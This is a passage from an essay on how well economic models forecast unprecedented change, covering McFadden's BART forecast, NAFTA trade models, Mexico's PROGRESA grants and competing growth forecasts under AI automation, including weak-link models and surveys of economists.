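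McFadden's model gives each way of travelling a score, V, which depends on its cost and on the time a commuter spends riding, walking and waiting. The probability that the commuter chooses an option is e^V for that option divided by the sum of e^V for all the options. If driving scores 0 and the bus scores −1, 73 percent drive and 27 percent take the bus. If a train with a score of −1.5 is added, 14 percent take the train, 63 percent drive and 23 percent take the bus.

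The team could estimate how much commuters cared about time and money by looking at their choices between cars and buses. It then applied those estimates to the planned fares and timetables to score the train as an option. Nobody had used the railway yet, but the model treated it as a new combination of familiar costs and delays.

McFadden compared the forecast with the choices of 631 commuters in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2001).

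| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 percent | 59.9 percent |
| Sharing a car | 22.9 percent | 21.7 percent |
| Bus | 14.9 percent | 12.2 percent |
| BART | 6.3 percent | 6.2 percent |

The match for BART was partly luck. The forecast had a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so any share between roughly 1 and 11 percent would have been consistent with the model. But that range excludes the official forecast of 15 percent. According to a retrospective in Access Magazine, total ridership also fell far short of official expectations, with 131,400 riders in 1975 instead of 258,500.

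The formula has a well-known flaw. In the example above, it predicts that the train will take the same proportion of passengers from cars as from buses, even if the train is much more like a bus. In an extreme case, half of a city's commuters drive and half take red buses, and the city then paints some of the buses blue. The formula treats the blue bus as a new option and predicts that commuters will split equally among cars, red buses and blue buses, although no driver has a reason to switch. So describing a new thing by its familiar attributes works only if the description also captures how closely it competes with what people already use.

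### Trade after the tariffs came down

The North American Free Trade Agreement, or NAFTA, took effect in 1994 and removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Economists had studied it beforehand with general equilibrium models, which calculate the prices at which supply matches demand in every industry at once. Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* reviewed the results of four teams, who estimated the gain at 2 to 5 percent of GDP for Mexico and about 0.1 percent for the United States.

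The models also forecast how much each industry would trade. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, checked three of the most prominent models and found that they had drastically underestimated the growth of trade and failed to predict much of the variation between industries. In a 2014 keynote address, he compared the forecasts from one of them, by Horacio Sobarzo, with the actual change in Mexico's imports from its two partners between 1989 and 2009. The table shows six of the 21 industries, with imports measured relative to Mexican GDP. The column for little-traded goods gives the results of a simple rule that Kehoe and two colleagues devised later.

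| Industry | Sobarzo's model | Little-traded goods rule | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | −2.7 percent | 115.9 percent | 218.5 percent |
| Metal products | 9.5 percent | 90.9 percent | 94.8 percent |
| Machinery (nonelectrical) | 20.7 percent | 76.9 percent | 115.8 percent |
| Textiles | −1.2 percent | 175.7 percent | 131.3 percent |
| Leather | −0.4 percent | 245.5 percent | 60.0 percent |
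| Petroleum | −6.8 percent | 68.1 percent | −71.2 percent |
| Correlation over all 21 industries | −0.12 | 0.47 | |

Sobarzo's model predicted too little growth in 19 of the 21 industries. It predicted that imports would fall in nine, but they rose in eight of those. Kehoe said that the correlations between forecasts and outcomes averaged about zero for the models economists had presented at a 1992 conference on NAFTA. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts and outcomes lie on a rising straight line, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the forecasts are no help in predicting which industries will grow most.

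The main reason he gave is that trade grew disproportionately in goods that the countries had hardly traded before, which the models leave out. In these models, a lower tariff multiplies existing trade. For example, if a 10 percent tariff disappears and buyers respond with an elasticity of 3, imports rise by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). A product with imports of $30 million gains $10 million, one with $30,000 gains $10,000, and one that nobody imports gains nothing. Goods with little trade are numerous. When Kehoe ranked 1,855 products that Canada sold to Mexico, the smallest 1,326 together made up a tenth of the trade, as much as the largest six.

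The simple rule uses only this fact. It predicts that an industry will grow more if little-traded goods make up a larger share of its trade. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl, in *Using the new products margin to predict the industry-level impact*, found that the rule did significantly better than the original models, but they devised it after NAFTA, when they could already see what the models had missed. By Kehoe and Ruhl's estimate, little-traded goods accounted for only 10 percent of the growth in trade between NAFTA countries. The missing channel can therefore help explain which industries grew, but probably not why the models underestimated the total so badly.

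Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, ran a fairer test on other agreements. They applied a standard model from the Global Trade Analysis Project to four that took effect between 2004 and 2008, and compared predicted with actual growth by industry in eight trade flows, such as Chile's exports to China. The correlation ranged from −0.36 to 0.27 and averaged zero. For predictions based on the rule about little-traded goods, the correlation averaged 0.49, but was only 0.07 for Chile's exports to China. They left out two industries whose trade had changed for unrelated reasons. One was petroleum, where US exports to Chile soared after new drilling techniques raised American production.

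This result counts against Hanson's demand for vetted concepts. The Global Trade Analysis Project has a worldwide network of researchers, and policymakers use its model widely, but the model did worse than a rule with a single variable. Long use by many experts didn't make it reliable in new conditions, because its users kept refining a framework that lacked an important channel. Friedman judged theories by their predictions, so he would have chosen the simpler rule.

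One defense of the trade models is that they forecast only the effect of an agreement, whereas the data reflect everything that happened in those years. Kehoe's own work shows how much this can matter. His slides for the 2014 address describe a model of Spain, which joined the European Community in 1986 and replaced many of its taxes with a value-added tax. The model's forecasts for nine groups of consumer prices had a correlation of −0.08 with the actual changes. When he added the other shocks that hit Spain that year, the correlation rose to 0.94. The shocks alone gave 0.87, so most of the improvement came from information nobody had beforehand. For government revenues and payments, which the tax reform affected directly, the original forecast had a correlation of 0.99, although this is based on only five figures.

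A model can thus be right about a policy and still look useless if other events matter more. But this defence doesn't work for the NAFTA models. According to Kehoe and colleagues, adding the actual tariff changes with the rest of the world made the models only slightly more accurate.

Other trade models have left out a different factor, productivity growth within individual firms. According to a University of Nottingham summary, Holger Breinlich and Alejandro Cuñat examined the earlier agreement between Canada and the United States and found that most models predicted productivity gains about ten times too small relative to the growth in trade. When the two economists allowed individual firms to become more productive, the predictions fitted the data, but this correction too was made after the outcome was known.

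### School grants in Mexican villages

In the late 1990s, Mexico started a programme called PROGRESA that paid mothers in poor villages if their children attended school. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to receive the grants from 1998, and the other 186 had to wait. In late 1998, the grants increased with the child's grade, from 70 pesos a month in the third to 255 for girls in the ninth. The economist Paul Schultz estimated that the programme raised enrolment in the first year of secondary school from about 58 to 69 percent.

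In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2002) asked whether a model could have predicted such effects without any data on families receiving grants. They modelled parents who decide each year whether their children go to school or work and whether to have another child. They estimated the model using data on families in the waiting villages, and on the other families only from before the programme began. They then added the grants to the model and compared the predicted effects with those in the trial.

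No family in these data had received money for sending a child to school, but children's potential wages varied from place to place, which made a forecast possible. Suppose a family earns 1,000 pesos a month and its child could earn another 600. With a grant of 200 for attending school, the family has 1,200 if the child studies and 1,600 if the child works. A family that earns 1,200 pesos, and whose child could earn 400, faces the same choice without a grant. If the two families care about the same things, we can predict what the first will do with the grant from what the second does without it.

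In the version published in 2006, Todd and Wolpin report that the model's predictions tracked the experimental results. They also used the model to find a different grant schedule that would keep children in school longer at a similar cost. The trial could not test this prediction, because no village received that schedule.

The success is less clear-cut than McFadden's. Todd and Wolpin worked after the trial, so they could have known roughly what the model should predict, even though they estimated it without the treated families. The assumption that families treat a grant like a change in wages and income is also open to doubt. Economists who later fitted a model to the trial data found that the grants raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in children's wages would have. Some of this difference is expected, because only the grant makes the family richer. But families may also have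 responded to the condition itself or to the money going to mothers, neither of which had varied among families without grants.

### Familiar attributes and missing channels

McFadden, Todd and Wolpin could describe something new in terms of time and money, which had already varied among the people they studied. The trade economists could do the same, because a tariff is part of a price and tariffs had changed many times before. But their models failed because much of the response came through goods whose trade could not grow in those models. A model must therefore describe the new thing well and also include the main ways it affects the outcome.

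Hanson's machine-labour model describes machines by a familiar attribute, the cost of the work they do, but its main version leaves out any effect of machine researchers on technology. If that effect is large, the model could miss most of the change, as the trade models did. Yudkowsky's model includes this effect, but it depends on the speed of thought, for which there are no observations comparable to commuters choosing between fast and slow buses.

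The successful forecasts also concerned fairly small changes. BART carried about 6 percent of trips to work, and the school grants were too small to replace a family's income. Neither forecast had to account for much change in the rest of the economy. A model of an economy that doubles every 18 months has to get wages, interest rates, saving and research right at once, and an error in one affects the others.

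We can't infer from these cases how often such forecasts succeed. Economists remember BART because the forecast was good, and Kehoe and others checked trade models unusually closely. The eight trade flows are the closest to a systematic test here, but they cover only one standard model and one kind of policy. There seems to be no general review that compares economists' forecasts for unprecedented conditions with what happened.

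Broader checks of rail forecasts have been discouraging. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) found that the rail projects in its sample attracted on average only about half the passengers forecast. The retrospective in Access Magazine notes that few later forecasts for American rail systems came close, even though McFadden's method was available to everyone. Many of these forecasts came from people who wanted the railway built, so the errors may reflect the forecasters' interests more than the limits of the models.

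## What do standard growth models say once machines can do all the work?

Economists have put machine workers into most of the standard growth models. The results are often more dramatic than those of Hanson's machine-labour model, and they follow from equations taught in a first course on growth. The models give modest forecasts only if economists also assume that machines will be unable to do some essential work for a long time.

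### When machines can replace workers

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Production consists of many tasks, and people do each one until someone invents a machine for it. The tasks add up to the familiar production function

Y = A × K^c × L^(1−c)

where c reflects the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves at a rate g, output per person grows at g/(1 − c) in the long run, because each improvement also pays for more machines, which raise output again. With g at 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent when c is a third, 2 percent when it is a half, and 10 percent when it is nine tenths.

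This simple version conflicts with the historical record. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, which under this version should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income. Both stayed roughly level for most of the twentieth century, as Kaldor's regularities show.

Trammell and Korinek look at an economy in which machines can replace workers completely. Capital then doesn't need people to operate it, so it can grow by reinvestment alone. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 and produces $50,000 of goods a year, the economy saves 20 percent of its output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. The machine workforce then grows by 5 percent a year (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05). If a machine costs $50,000, the workforce grows by 15 percent a year, and at $25,000 it grows by 35 percent, which is explosive. So full automation with expensive machines could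 produce quite ordinary growth, but if the machines keep getting cheaper, the growth rate keeps rising.

People might save less as interest rates rise, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about preferences, saving would not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Automating research alone makes growth hyperbolic only if β is below 1, but automating production as well makes it hyperbolic for any value of β. The number of machine researchers then grows every year even if technology doesn't improve, so research effort eventually outgrows the difficulty of research. Each improvement in technology also makes their number grow faster.

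| Machines replace people in | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|
| Production, with constant technology | Exponential, at a rate that depends on the cost of machines |
| Production, with technology improving at a constant rate | The growth rate keeps rising, but output never becomes infinite |
| Research only | Hyperbolic if β is below 1 |
| Production and research | Hyperbolic for any β |

The table leaves out land, minerals and energy, which machines cannot multiply. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 percent. If it stays at 5 percent and machines do all the work in production, output grows 20 times as fast as technology instead of 1.5 times as fast. Output would then grow 20 percent a year if technology grew 1 percent a year. If research were automated too, growth would be hyperbolic for any β below 20.

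If resources were hard to replace, the share would instead rise towards 100 percent, and growth would stop. Trammell and Korinek consider such a limit unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But if energy use rose in step with output at 20 percent a year, it would equal all the energy in that sunlight in about 47 years.

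This transition can begin even if machines don't get cheaper. In an extension that Trammell and Korinek credit partly to Hanson, rising wages eventually make a machine worker profitable, whatever it costs. If capital earns a third of income and a machine worker costs $1 million, investors start building them once the economy has $500,000 of other capital per worker. If capital per worker starts at half that amount and grows 2 percent a year, it reaches $500,000 in 35 years. Trammell and Korinek infer that rapid growth will probably arrive at some point, whether or not current data show signs of it. Their argument assumes that someone can build a machine for every kind of work at some price.

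### Weak links

As Thorstad noted, a process can become at most ten times as fast if a tenth of it cannot speed up. Economists call tasks that hold back the rest weak links, because improvements elsewhere can't make up for them.

An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks leads to the same arithmetic. If output of some tasks becomes unlimited and the rest stay as they are, total output rises by a factor of

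1/(1 − a)

where a is the share of total costs that went to the improved tasks. The factor is 2 for half of all costs, 10 for 90 percent, and has no limit at 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general formula for an elasticity σ, which raises this factor to the power σ/(1 − σ). The forecast depends very strongly on σ.

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
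|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.3 times the output | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90 percent | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99 percent | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 100 percent | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited software would make the country only 2 percent richer with σ at 0.5. Jones and Tonetti put all the cognitive work that people now do at a third of the economy, and they calculate that an unlimited supply of it would make the country 18 percent richer with σ at 0.3.

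These figures leave out the workers who used to do the automated tasks. If they can all move to the remaining tasks, output there rises too, and with σ at 0.5 the total gain is the square of the factor in the table. Automating half the tasks then quadruples output, and automating 90 percent raises it a hundredfold. Software engineers can't all become electricians in a year or two, so the smaller figures are better for the short run and the larger ones for the long run.

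Weak links also solve the problem with Zeira's model. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If that fraction is 1 percent and σ is 0.5, output per person eventually grows by 2 percent a year. After 230 years, machines do 90 percent of the tasks that people did at the start, yet growth is still steady. In one of their examples, capital's share of income levels off at about a third. Automation keeps adding to this share, but automated tasks also become cheaper, which reduces it.

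An economy can grow at 2 percent a year forever as it gets ever closer to full automation, but if it reaches full automation, its growth rate can rise without limit. Steady growth requires automation to proceed at just the right pace, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists don't know enough about automation to say what pace to expect.

Hanson's model has an elasticity of substitution of one between its inputs, so weak links hardly matter in it. When he reserved a 5 percent role for human workers, output still doubled every 27 months. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same role would eventually limit growth to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks. The elasticity is therefore a crucial assumption, by Solow's standard, in any model of near-complete automation.

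There is decent evidence that σ has been below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and recent studies that find values of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also adapt by automating more tasks. They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income that US businesses pay for computers and related technology has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen.

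Charles Jones makes a similar argument in the summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts his point that an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. He illustrates weak links with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. In the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who uses AI to attack a single essential system can do great damage.

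The history of computers shows that an enormous improvement in one input can leave growth unchanged. It provides no evidence about what happens when people no longer do any essential task, because people have always done most of the work as measured by cost. US workers still receive around 60 percent of national income. Modern economies have always been in or near the first row of the table above, and the dispute is about the last two rows.

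### Projecting from past automation

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti tried to base a forecast on what automation has done so far. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come as the machine keeps getting cheaper. If the task cost $100 at the switch and the machine gets 5 percent cheaper every year, the task costs $60 ten years later, whereas a person's work would have improved very little.

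To apply the model to US data, they needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade. No statistics record this, so they had an AI system, OpenAI's Deep Research, list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each period. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did, compared with 4.2 percent in the computer industry.

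By one estimate, machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would have been lost, even with much better machines for the tasks already automated.

Jones and Tonetti call their measurement of tasks "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. When they halve the rate of automation, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. When they raise σ from 0.3 to 0.5, the growth lost by stopping automation in 1950 equals 134 percent of actual growth. They label the paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change, as some already have. The minimum gap between machines and people across industries was 5 points in the February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.*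 (2026), but is 3 in the March version.

For the future, they add an idea production function with λ set to 1 and β set to 3, the values that Bloom and colleagues' data suggest for the whole economy. Research uses the same mix of machines and people as production, so automation speeds up both. They then run the model with two sets of numbers.

The first set assumes that automation continues as it has in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would be without the acceleration. The second set assumes that the entire economy changes as quickly as the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. (Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by a critic, cites 13 percent growth for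 2040 from another version.) Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks. US income per person has been growing at about 2 percent a year, so the second set describes a break that hasn't happened yet.

Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens at the end of automation. In one case, machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes. In another, 3 percent of tasks always require a person, and growth falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. With the numbers for private business, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so even perfect growth statistics from that period would not show which path the economy was on.

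Their forecast for the distant future is also close to the point where growth has no limit. In the model, Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ × n/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. The private business data give a Φ of 0.95, so with population growth of 1 percent the economy would eventually grow by 19 percent a year. With Φ at 0.9 it would grow by 9 percent, and with Φ at 1 or above growth has no limit. By their approximation, Φ passes 1 if machines take over 1.75 percent of people's remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7. That difference is far too small to detect from an AI system's judgements about tasks in 1957.

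The projection of slow growth over the coming decades is more reliable than this, because the model takes a very long time to get near its final growth rate. The projection depends mainly on the assumption that tasks will pass from people to machines about as slowly as before.

### Could growth exceed 10 percent within 15 years?

Leading figures at AI companies expect much more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, writing in a personal capacity, quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year. They also quote an Anthropic researcher who advises people to plan for an economy that doubles repeatedly during the 2030s. Moll and Imas accept that AI systems are improving explosively, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years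 and call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

They don't think growth theory rules out such speeds. A slightly extended version of Solow's model, with innocent-looking numbers, produces an explosion. Their objection is that such models tacitly assume five things:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
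- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI takes over research.

Weak links matter again for the second assumption, this time through what people buy. If automated goods make up 20 percent of spending and their output grows by 50 percent a year, they add 10 percentage points to growth. If they become so cheap that they make up only 5 percent of spending, the same increase adds 2.5 points. People may spend the money they save on personal services, or on land and other things that machines cannot make more of.

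Moll and Imas also suggest asking how rich a country will be before asking how fast it will grow. Most people would consider a doubling of income in 15 years large, and it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Income levels make a growth forecast easier to understand, but surprise at a large number isn't evidence against it, since someone in 1700 would have been just as surprised by the income of 2000.

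They have publicly bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet tests a weaker claim than the one in their article, because they would win even if growth reached 12 percent.

Moll and Imas say that all five assumptions must hold, but it is doubtful that the last one must. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which models the US economy up to 2030, reaches 15 percent growth almost without it. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, although the authors state that the views are their own. Anton Korinek heads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes another author, Peter McCrory,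 as an Anthropic economist. Charles Jones also wrote the more cautious paper with Tonetti.

The model uses weak links, with σ set at 0.5. The user has to supply assumptions about the future of AI, including which tasks it can do, how widely firms adopt it, how much it improves each task, and whether it replaces workers or assists them. The paper works through three scenarios and attaches no probabilities to them. The shares of tasks in the table come from Axios.

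| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks that AI does or assists with | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4 percent | 1.6 percent higher | Up by a tenth of a point |
| Substantial | 12 percent | 8.3 percent higher | 4.6 percent |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32 percent higher | Nearly 12 percent |

These gains are compatible with the simple weak-link formula. If we treat task shares as cost shares and hold the rest of the economy fixed, the formula allows output to rise by at most 4, 14 and 50 percent. The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth in 2030 because nearly all of its gain arrives after 2027. If automation stopped there, output would stay high but growth would soon fall back. A year of 15 percent growth is therefore a much weaker claim than a decade of it, and people who argue publicly about "double-digit growth" often don't distinguish between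 the two.

i-SCOOP's *How AI could shape economic growth in 2030 according to Anthropic* says that for growth of this size, AI has to become better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work and do nearly all of it without supervision. Firms also have to adopt it very quickly. In this scenario, by 2030 AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, labour's share of income has dropped from 60 to 45 percent, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If AI goes from doing almost no tasks to doing a third of them in four years, it takes over about 10 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. That is roughly six times the rate Jones and Tonetti found for private business and more than twice the rate they found for the computer industry, though the two papers don't define tasks in quite the same way.

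Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, because laboratories still depend on physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call this result surprising and probably too low, since they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* nevertheless says that self-improving AI systems are likely to drive the change in the extreme scenario. The model includes any such self-improvement in its assumptions about what AI can do by 2030, so the 15 percent figure is not evidence for it.

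The paper also assumes that robots make no rapid progress and that AI causes neither a financial crisis nor a slump in demand. Leaving out rapid progress in robots probably makes its growth figures too low, and leaving out a crisis or slump could make them much too high. Moll and Imas's third point is that, in a severe slump, a country with 12 percent unemployment might not find buyers for all it could produce.

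### The case against relying on past automation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the objections to explosive growth while working at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. They later co-founded Mechanize, a company trying to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the question. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives three reasons to expect growth about ten times as fast as today's. First, AI workers would restore the old loop in which a richer economy supports more workers, who have more ideas. Second, the number of AI workers could grow far faster than any human population. Third, if AI workers took over many tasks within a few years, output would jump, as it does in the extreme scenario for 2030.

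They then assess nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and slow automation, and judge that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They also find that the prediction holds under many changes to the model. For example, it doesn't require research to produce increasing returns, and it remains when investment takes time.

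This shows that the prediction doesn't depend on one odd equation, but nearly all the variants assume that AI can replace people in most or all tasks. The review is therefore better evidence of what would follow from such machines than of whether they will exist. A conclusion that explosive growth is plausible also falls well short of the evidence Thorstad demanded from its defenders.

The cost of machine workers is another gap. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, acknowledges that nobody knows how much computing power a full substitute for a worker would need, or how much robots would add to the price. In the earlier example, lowering the price of a machine from $100,000 to $25,000 raised growth from 5 percent to 35 percent.

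Growth may speed up well before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a later Epoch AI model in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and can exceed 30 percent once AI has automated about 50 to 70 percent. Although this seems to contradict the idea of weak links, it is fairly close to the result of Korinek and colleagues, who get 15 percent growth when AI does nearly a third of the work. The models disagree mainly about how quickly tasks are automated. Both of these automate tasks very quickly, whereas Jones and Tonetti get 2 percent growth from an economy that took more than a century to automate 81 percent of its tasks.

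Dominic Coey (2026) criticizes Jones and Tonetti on this point in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He accepts their work as a measurement of past automation but doubts that it should change the mind of anyone who expects AI to be different, because nothing in the model is specific to AI and forty or more years of data give little weight to what researchers learned in the last three to five. This is Lucas's critique applied to machines, because the parameters that describe how ideas improve may change once AI does the research. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, or choose better experiments, which would raise λ.

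He also suggests several changes to the model, the most important of which is to let research concentrate on bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern. But if automated tasks account for 10 percent of costs and human tasks for 90, making the human tasks 10 percent cheaper saves nine times as much as doing the same for the automated ones, so inventors should be expected to focus on the human tasks.

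But that incentive isn't new. Hospitals and schools have paid high wages for decades, and inventors would have earned fortunes by automating nursing or teaching. Past data already include any results of their efforts. For Coey's point to change the forecast, AI must make bottlenecks easier as well as more profitable to remove.

Coey also proposes a separate stock of digital workers, which firms could expand by investing in it. This changes less than it seems to, because machines in the existing model can already replace people perfectly in any task they can do cheaply enough. Digital workers would matter if they could do many more tasks than earlier machines, but their effect would then still depend on how quickly the range of tasks grows. His proposal to treat ideas about AI separately from other ideas changes the model more. A model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI that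 improves itself much faster than other technology improves, or Yudkowsky's loop between chips and researchers.

Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Jones and Tonetti anticipated part of the criticism with their second set of numbers, in which every industry changes as fast as computers did. But that speed comes from an industry in which people did the research, so it isn't an upper limit.

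### What is new on each side

The cautious forecasts also depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to check. The table sorts the main ones.

| | New form | New range | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Very little | Weak links stay equally strong as machines take over the last fifth of tasks | Values of λ and β measured on human research also apply when machines do most of it |
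| Moll and Imas | Very little | Spending keeps shifting away from automated goods when nearly all goods are automated | People still pay for human service when machines can match it |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Very little | Tasks change hands several times faster than in the past | AI replaces human work within a task no more easily than one task replaces another |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Very little | Capital replaces labour with an elasticity above one, and the workforce grows by more than 10 percent a year | AI systems work in every occupation |
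| Coey | Separate stocks of AI ideas and digital workers | AI ideas advance much faster than other technology | AI changes λ and β |

Most of these economists use nearly the same equations, so we can't choose between their forecasts by asking, as Hanson does, whether a research community has vetted the equations. They disagree about which values to put into the equations, and about machines no one has used yet.

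A constant σ is a convenient simplification. The estimates come from tasks that firms found worth automating, such as threshing, typing and welding, and the last human tasks may be quite different. Jones and Tonetti's examples are rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia through a confused night. A good enough robot could do the rewiring, but the patient's family may want a person however good the machine is. The weak link would then be a matter of taste. It could last forever, or disappear within a generation if people who grew up with machine carers came to prefer them.

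AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who is "not sure our models of economic growth are up to the task" of extrapolating so far beyond experience. He explains that economists have to simplify and try to leave out only details that would not change the answer much. They learned which details those are from economies that grew by a few percent a year.

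## How do economists react to unprecedented assumptions, and what is their reaction worth?

Yudkowsky expected most economists to reject both 2008 models. Nobody polled economists about them, so we can only check his prediction against what economists have since written about similar assumptions. The best recent evidence is a survey on how fast the US economy would grow if AI advanced very quickly. In 2021, two economists also reviewed a report on explosive growth and explained which steps of its argument they doubted.

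### Growth forecasts from economists and others

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. About half of the AI experts worked for AI companies, and the rest worked in policy research. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour.

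Respondents read descriptions of three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can assist in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would adopt AI.

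On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in US output. The last column gives the median respondent's own range, with a 10 percent chance that growth falls below it and a 10 percent chance that growth is above it.

| Group | All things considered, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 | Range for the rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
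|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| AI experts | 3.0 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3 to 9.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| General public | 2.8 percent | 3.5 percent | 4.5 percent | 2.5 to 7.1 percent |

Under the economists' rapid forecast, the US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than under their ordinary forecast. Growth would still be a little slower than the 4.1 percent a year the country averaged from 1951 to 1973. Even the upper end of the median economist's range is far below the 45 percent in Hanson's model. The median AI expert expects faster growth than the median economist, but also nothing close to explosive growth.

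The forecasts address a slightly different question from the one Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most tasks, whereas Hanson's machines can do every job, and the last few tasks make an enormous difference in models with weak links. AI also reaches the described capabilities by the end of 2030, but the first forecast covers the five years up to 2029 and the second starts in 2045. Someone who expected a burst of 15 percent growth in the 2030s, followed by a return to normal, could have given low figures for both periods.

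The sample is another weakness. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and two respondents came from their list of well-known economists. Those who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and location made little difference, but it can't correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

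### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Published forecasts differ far more than these medians. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 30 percentage points for AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, compiles many of these forecasts. In one of the earliest, from March 2023, two Goldman Sachs economists forecast 1.5 points. Two months later, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek forecast 2.8 points.

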